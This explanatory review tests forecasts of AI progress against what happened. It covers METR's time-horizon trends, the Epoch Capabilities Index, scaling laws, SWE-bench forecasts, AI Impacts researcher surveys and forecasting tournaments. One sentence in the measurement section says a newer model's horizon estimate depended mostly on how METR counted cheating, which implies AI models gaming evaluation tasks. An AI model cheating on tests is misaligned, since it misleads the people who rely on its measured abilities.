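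Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon means that an AI system succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take people 12 hours. AI systems usually finish much faster than people do, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations. An employer cannot hand over every job of up to 12 hours, because half the attempts at 12-hour tasks fail and horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. On tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

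METR has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If its tasks are unusually easy for AI, every measured horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will hardly change. The slope also matters more for distant forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if the true horizons were half as long as measured, AI would reach one-month tasks 0.6 years later than the trend implied in early 2025. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

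### Checking the trend a year later

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Their paper first appeared in March 2025, but the 207-day figure comes from a later version that adds o3, which OpenAI released that April. The rounded figure of seven months gives nearly the same forecast.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 346 days later, on February 5, 2026. At a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.67 times in that period, to about 3.2 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as long. Even the shortest doubling time in the 95% interval, 166 days, gives only 4.2 hours.

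The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. According to METR (2026), removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The old trend was therefore too slow even after METR revised the newest results downwards.

Kwa and colleagues also reported faster doubling times for more recent models. The table shows the horizon that each doubling time implied for February 2026. The skill score compares each forecast's error, measured in doublings, with the error of a forecast that the horizon would stay at one hour.

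| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025, all tasks | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 0.47 |
| Models from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | 4.0 hours | 0.56 |
| Models from 2024, all tasks | 143 days | 5.4 hours | 0.68 |
| Models from 2024, without the shortest tasks | About 3 months | About 14 hours | 0.94 |

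All four beat "no change", and the trends based on the least data did best.

The 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) published in January 2026 for models released since 2024 would give about 15 hours. The fit included models released after February 2025, so it was not a forecast from that date and can be tested fairly only on models released after the fit. Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Starting from there, 73 days of growth gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 9.4 hours with the 89-day doubling time and 6.9 hours with the 196-day doubling time for the whole series. The faster trend again came closer, but this is weak evidence because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

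### Long or recent data

METR found the most accurate of these trends first but chose not to rely on it. In exploratory work for the 2025 paper, METR measured nine models from 2023 and 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, while including those from 2023 gave a slower trend. METR judged that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. It wrote 66 short tasks, most of which take people a few seconds, to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. The longer series made the slope much more certain but the one-year forecast less accurate.

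The paper acknowledged the faster trend, reporting that o3 lay well above the long-run line (p = 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the trend had not changed). It also warned that only seven leading models had come out in 2024 and 2025, too few to tell a real acceleration from noise. This left readers with two forecasts. On the long trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029. On the recent trend, half the probability for that date fell in 2027 or even late 2026.

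METR's reasons for caution were sound. As with cost forecasts, a short history makes distant extrapolations unreliable. Recent trends also depend more than longer ones on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged and revised its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

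A forecaster might favor recent data because the cause of progress may have changed. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this was more likely to speed up the trend than slow it, but it could also have been a one-time gain from easy improvements. Forecasters had to judge whether the new kind of training would keep working, because they could not settle the question by choosing a different time window.

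Forecasting the midpoint between the long and recent trends did not work well either. Todd says his early 2025 forecasts often lay halfway between the two, and that progress then followed the faster one. For the time horizon, the midpoint between 3.2 and 14 hours on a logarithmic scale is 6.7 hours, little more than half the measured value. A forecaster who thought both trends plausible would have done better to give the whole range, which contained the result.

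Extrapolating a long trend also underestimated growth in a different kind of time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers problems that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes, and even the bottom of their wider range is 8 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solves nearly all their tasks, but the prediction was still too slow by more than a year.

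These misses all come from the same period of rapid progress, so they do not show that recent data gives better forecasts in general. If reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains in 2025, the 207-day trend might have been more accurate. It makes sense to publish both trends and say how much weight each gets and why.

A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. AI would reach it in February 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every 97 days, as it did over the previous year, or in April 2028 if it returned to the slower trend of doubling every 207 days. Even the later date is before the 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues gave, which began in mid-2028. They had warned that most of their uncertainty came from two things the interval left out, changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

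### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single series can speed up because of something peculiar to its tasks, so it helps to compare it with another. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Like METR's method, it draws on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. The index can therefore keep measuring progress on harder benchmarks as easier ones saturate. However, unlike an hour of work, a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

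Growth in the index also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate after April 2024 was about 15 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 8.

The faster rate has continued in later models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending the faster rate from there gives about 166 for September 2026, while the slower rate gives about 158. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch AI's earlier data already covered the first few months of that period, so only the remaining months test the extrapolation. An Epoch AI update with data to September 1, 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so this measure shows no sign of a second acceleration.

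This makes it less likely that the faster time-horizon trend came only from METR's choice of tasks. But the two series are not independent. They measure many of the same models, so a change in how companies train those models would affect both. Epoch AI also identified the 2024 break in hindsight. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had only a few months of faster progress as evidence.

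### Where the measurement gives out

METR can measure a time horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the AI system sometimes fails. Its task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest are estimates. It lacks usable human times for 29% of tasks in the whole suite, according to a statistical reanalysis of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

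The human times are also imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because of this error, the tasks listed as longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated most. An AI system that solves them then appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

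METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways. The last column of the table shows the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that each result implies, assuming that model's horizon stays at 60 minutes. METR found that these recalculations affected older models' horizons much less.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes | 97 days |
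| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 143 days |

Leaving out the public tasks made such a difference mainly because Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. Very easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical system was strictly better. Removing the surprising failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

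All the results in the table are longer than the 3.2 hours that the 207-day trend predicted, so we can be fairly confident that this trend was too slow, though by how much is less clear. If the true figure is 12 hours, the three-month trend was the best forecast, but if it is nearer 5 hours, the 143-day trend was almost exactly right.

Some criticisms of METR's data affect the horizons themselves more than the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's sample of people is very small and biased. The choice of people does matter, because on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Measured by METR's method, the people it hired had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme encouraged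 people to give up early.

Errors in the human times for tasks would change the doubling time if the times for long tasks were less accurate than those for short ones, which is plausible because most of the long ones are estimates. METR acknowledges that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 for this reason. The doubling time would stay the same if the times for all tasks were too long by the same factor.

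The objection about contrived tasks is harder to answer. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as involving a novel situation or requiring real-time coordination. Each additional kind lowered AI success rates by about 8 percentage points. AI improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the suite, which is somewhat reassuring. But the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the trend for work like that is unknown.

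Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's graph represent equal progress. Their statistical model estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, and it did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scores they used. This supports their way of measuring current systems, but it doesn't test whether the trend will continue, because they held back tasks and not later models.

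Oddly, the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimate, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how fast AI has improved at these tasks but a less reliable guide to how many hours of human work that improvement represents. This problem is more serious for tasks longer than those in the current suite, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily from 30-hour tasks to month-long ones. A correct forecast of ability could then still be converted into the wrong number of hours.

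METR's time-horizon series no longer gives usable values for the newest models. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last point on the graph, added in May 2026, is Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a month later, depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. It may therefore never be possible to check a forecast of a 30-hour horizon for the end of 2026.

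More long tasks would help, but the original suite of 170 tasks already required more than 2,500 hours of timed human work. High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

Trends over time leave out the reason for progress. A scaling law predicts performance from an input, usually the computing power used for training, rather than from the date. Developers use such laws to predict how a large model will perform before they pay to train it.

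What they predict best is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually follows. A common form of the law is:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to small models. No amount of computing power can bring the loss below c, because text is never fully predictable.

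Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and have losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. If the loss has a floor of 1.5, the parts above the floor are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts that part by 20%. A model with 1,000,000 units has had four more tenfold increases, which leave 1.28 × 0.8⁴ = 0.52 above the floor, for a predicted loss of 2.02. The forecast does not depend much on the exact floor. A floor of 1.7 fits the three small models almost as well and gives a predicted loss of 2.09.

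OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. These predictions worked well for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

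OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, so they were real forecasts. But outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used.

Task scores are harder to predict than loss because small, steady improvements can produce sudden jumps. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 11% of the time. At 90% per step the success rate is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. A forecaster who saw only the scores of small models, all near zero, would have little to extrapolate from.

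*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a 30% probability scores a point if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of both the right answer and the particular wrong answers change as models grow. The loss on the correct text does not show how probability is divided among the wrong answers.

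Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen predicted models' scores from those of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results and found that performance on a task followed a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Apparently minor changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. A company can therefore have good reason to trust its forecast of a new model's loss but know little about whether the model will be able to do a particular job.

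Even with a perfect scaling law, a forecaster could not give a date without also predicting when developers will have the computing power and how much training methods will have improved by then. A law fitted to one way of training may not apply to the next.

### A benchmark forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, followed most of the procedure at the start of this section. They tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 language models. To forecast how AI agents would perform, they chose a method with two steps. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026.

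The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6.1 points too high. A forecast of no change from the best valid score a year earlier, 62%, would have missed by 18.9 points, which gives the actual forecast a skill of 0.68. The error looks larger in log-odds, where the forecast implied 48% more progress than occurred. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because their method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

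The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may have made a score of 87% impossible, which probably explains part of the forecast's error. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 88% for almost the same date, so on this question a tested statistical method was hardly more accurate than asking interested people, many of whom had probably looked at the same scores.

Over roughly the same year, the long-run trend in time horizons gave a forecast that was much too low, and a carefully tested trend for SWE-bench Verified gave one that was too high. The measures probably explain part of the difference. A time horizon can keep doubling as long as METR has harder tasks, but a benchmark score rises more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

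## Testing surveys of AI researchers

Trend lines are little help with abilities that nobody has measured, such as doing every job that people do, so forecasters often ask the people who build AI systems. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually quote the year by which the surveyed researchers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance.

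### Who answers

AI Impacts invites every author it can find who published at leading venues in the previous year, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and later surveys added three conferences and a journal. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those contacted. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake.

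A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk have no special reason to open it. AI Impacts also pays respondents $50 and sends several reminders. In 2023 it looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did take part expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Because they were underrepresented, the published date was slightly too late.

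Researchers missing from the mailing list are harder to correct for. Leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on, so the sample probably includes too few of their researchers. These researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism, and nobody knows which would affect their answers more.

### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to the three points. Its curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, rises towards 100%, and can have a long tail. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it rarely passes through all three points exactly. In this example, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, reaching 10% after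 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

The next step is to average everyone's curves. The published date is the year the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give HLMI a 95%, a 40% and a 15% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then.

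Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. The choice of curve matters for the milestones below. A gamma curve starts at zero, so it cannot represent the answer "this has already happened", and it also cannot represent "never".

### Two ways to ask the same question

AI Impacts included an experiment in the survey by randomly splitting respondents into two halves. One half was given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the year by which HLMI would be that likely to exist. The other half was given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Someone with settled beliefs about when HLMI will arrive would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

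*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the group asked for years put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, while the group asked for probabilities at fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, possibly because a question that mentions 50 years makes distant dates seem normal. AI Impacts does not know which wording is more accurate and gives both equal weight, which produces a combined date of 2047.

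This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to plan around the forecast. A choice of wording that should be trivial moved it by 17 years, and random assignment rules out a difference between the two groups as the main cause. Surveying more people would not fix this, because it would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

Comparisons between years are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly identical. If each wording shifts the answers by a similar amount every time, the shift largely cancels out. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so researchers had changed their minds.

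### Every task and every job

The surveys' second question about human-level performance is when labour will be fully automated, meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year in which each forecast's probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
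| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. It became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.)

The 2023 dates are as hard to reconcile as those from 2024. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks what respondents think happens during the two generations when machines do AI research better and more cheaply than humans but still can't take over the remaining jobs.

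Deployment should not explain the gap, because both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored it. AI Impacts mentions other differences that could matter. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents consider four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further off. In 2023, respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, with 91 answers compared with 56 for healthcare.

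Whatever its cause, the gap is evidence against the validity of both dates. A valid question about when machines will match people at everything should get roughly the same answer when rephrased. When AI Impacts rephrased it, the answer changed by 69 years, nearly three times the number of years from 2023 to the HLMI date. At least one of the questions must measure something other than a considered belief about AI capabilities, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

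A third method gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But this assumes that researchers can judge the remaining distance, which is much of what is in dispute.

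### Checking the milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also ask about 39 narrower tasks, some of which now have outcomes. Each task gets about 250 estimates.

A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. A demonstration therefore proves that the task was feasible, perhaps up to a year earlier. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the task is infeasible or laboratories have not tried it. This makes it much easier to show that a forecast date was too late than that it was too early.

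The next table covers six tasks. "By 2033" means that the 2023 survey put the 50% date somewhere within ten years.

| Task | 50% date | Outcome | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | OpenAI's Codex model did this in 2021 | Little, though Codex had seen many such programs in training |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | In 2023 GPT-4 earned the top grade in a US school history exam that includes essays | Some, because the essay also has to pass plagiarism detectors |
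| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | Not achieved by 2022, when one of the fastest robots folded 30 to 40 garments an hour | Little about 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | 2050 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper | Some, because it did not sit the contest under exam conditions |
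| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | About 2060 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to Todd | A great deal |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey), about 2054 (2024 survey) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 | A great deal |

The dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys were mostly close. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average.

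The 2016 respondents' forecasts for the two easiest writing tasks were about three years too late, which is a good result for forecasts made eight to ten years ahead. Their forecasts were 25 years too late for the Putnam and too early for laundry. The errors fit a simple pattern, in which researchers underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in robotics. But these six tasks were chosen because they have clear or much-discussed outcomes, so they are not a fair sample of all 39. A list like this one can easily leave out tasks that the respondents expected soon but nobody has demonstrated.

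The respondents did not steadily correct their errors either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and finds that 15 of the dates had moved later by 2022 and 2023. The method may be part of the reason, because AI Impacts kept all the old tasks, including any that systems could arguably do already, and a gamma curve always puts the 50% date in the future. The 2023 date for simple Python code therefore reflects the form of the question more than what researchers thought Codex could do.

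### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, and mathematicians have agreed on a solution to only one. One of the unsolved problems is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions.

In December 2024, the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this rank by about 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that nobody has yet formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. If the proof is correct, the respondents' date was about 28 years too late.

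Even if the proof turns out to be flawed, the forecast could still be wrong, because the task is to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and the Millennium Prize is only an example. Another problem that AI has solved might qualify. Reasonable judges could disagree about that, because AI Impacts did not specify how famous or how old a problem has to be.

A 50% date of 2054 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. On the simplest gamma curve, where the chance is the same every year, a 50% date 30 years away implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree strongly would probably raise that figure. A correct proof would therefore have surprised the respondents as a group, but perhaps it should not be counted separately from the Putnam result and the solved open problems, since all three may come from one improvement in mathematical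 reasoning.

Other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd gave the milestone a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance to an easier target, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

The 2054 date is also odd beside the survey's other results. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved five years earlier, while that for the mathematics problem moved about four years later. In 2024, the respondents as a group expected machines to outperform people at every task in 2042 but to need another 12 years to solve a Millennium problem. The two dates are logically compatible, because human mathematicians have not solved those problems either. But machines that were better and cheaper than every mathematician could work on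 the problems in enormous numbers, and 12 years is a long time for them to do so without solving one.

### Older predictions

Before these surveys, most evidence about AI experts came from their public predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were no different from lay people's. Both results became popular reasons to ignore AI forecasts. A date that is always 20 years away suggests that forecasters are not learning from what happens.

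The comparison of experts with lay people in Armstrong and Sotala's study was a mistake. In 2016 Grace noticed that the data set had no column recording whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry, and they agreed that this was an error. The study therefore does not show whether experts predict AI better than other people.

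The clustering at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it may partly reflect who makes public predictions. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to write an article about it than one who expects it in 80. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking everyone on its list. Its HLMI dates were 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the distance has not stayed fixed. But the dates are now within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, and if the next few surveys all give about 18 years, the old criticism will be worth reconsidering.

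The forecasts have not always moved in the same direction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than the date forecast in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, although Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was easier to meet.

### What the surveys are good for

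AI Impacts calls its respondents' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. It adds that individual answers differ so much that most of them must be far from the truth. This leaves open whether the average is accurate. It defends the surveys by arguing that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess.

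Grace also argues that the surveys correct false impressions of the field. She told TIME that listening to the five loudest AI researchers on Twitter gives "quite a different picture" from asking thousands. For example, the median respondent in every survey has given at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad, though some people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The responses refute that claim even if the probability is badly wrong.

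AI researchers can misjudge how much their views differ from those of their colleagues. When AI Impacts asked some respondents in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", even though the forecasts varied widely.

This defence shows that the surveys measure changes in opinion well, but not that their dates are reliable forecasts. The surveys have a defined population, constant wording and known response rates, so they are good evidence that between 2022 and 2023 published AI researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. The long delay before publication is a real weakness, because results about a change in opinion are more useful the sooner they appear. AI Impacts published the answers from December 2024 in September 2026, by which time some of those about mathematics were probably out of date.

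Even if a survey is prompt, the researchers may have been late to change their minds. The large shift of 13 years followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could see for themselves. If researchers mostly revise their dates after an impressive release, a new survey adds little to what a forecaster could learn from the release itself. It would be more useful to know whether their dates moved before the systems improved, but four surveys, with a six-year gap after the first, are too few to find out.

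A planner who needs a date from these surveys should use more than one. The 2023 survey gives 2040 and 2057 for the two wordings of the HLMI question, and 2116 for full automation. These differences don't matter if the planner would make the same decision for all three dates, but the survey can't settle a decision that depends on whether the date is 2040 or 2057.

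## Testing forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most of the dates in AI Impacts' surveys are decades away, and respondents receive the same $50 whether they are right or wrong. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels try to fix both problems by asking about events whose outcomes will soon be known and paying more for better forecasts.

### How tournaments and panels differ from surveys

AI Impacts asks when machines will do every task better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for the highest score any AI model will have reached on FrontierMath by the end of a given year. Panellists read the resolution criteria before they answer, and give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute awards prizes using proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best strategy. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rewards made forecasts more accurate.

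Metaculus lets forecasters revise their answers until a question closes, and a panel's organisers can put an old question to the same people again. If a new survey of different people gives an earlier date than the last one, some of the change may come from who replied.

Scores also show who forecasts well. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Most of the people known as superforecasters earned that label by finishing in its top 2% in one of those years. They stayed accurate in later years, but the questions were about geopolitics, so their skill might not carry over to questions about AI.

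Prizes work less well for distant questions, because few people will put in extra effort now for a payment in 2040. Some distant questions also have no objective answer. For a few of these, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panellists to predict what the panel will say in the future, a method that has caused confusion.

An early test of paid AI forecasts began in 2021, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of scores on several benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects). According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and scores on benchmarks such as MATH were much higher than forecasters had thought likely. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters'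 predictions were still too low. Two years of results on a few benchmarks are weak evidence, but a larger tournament soon showed a similar difference between the groups.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone submitted forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

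*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Despite these incentives, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

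The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
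| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes more than twice the probability the superforecasters did, but neither group put any of them above 50%.

The groups also disagree about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

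### The same people on green technology

The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, and even further off on machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

| Quantity in 2024 | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
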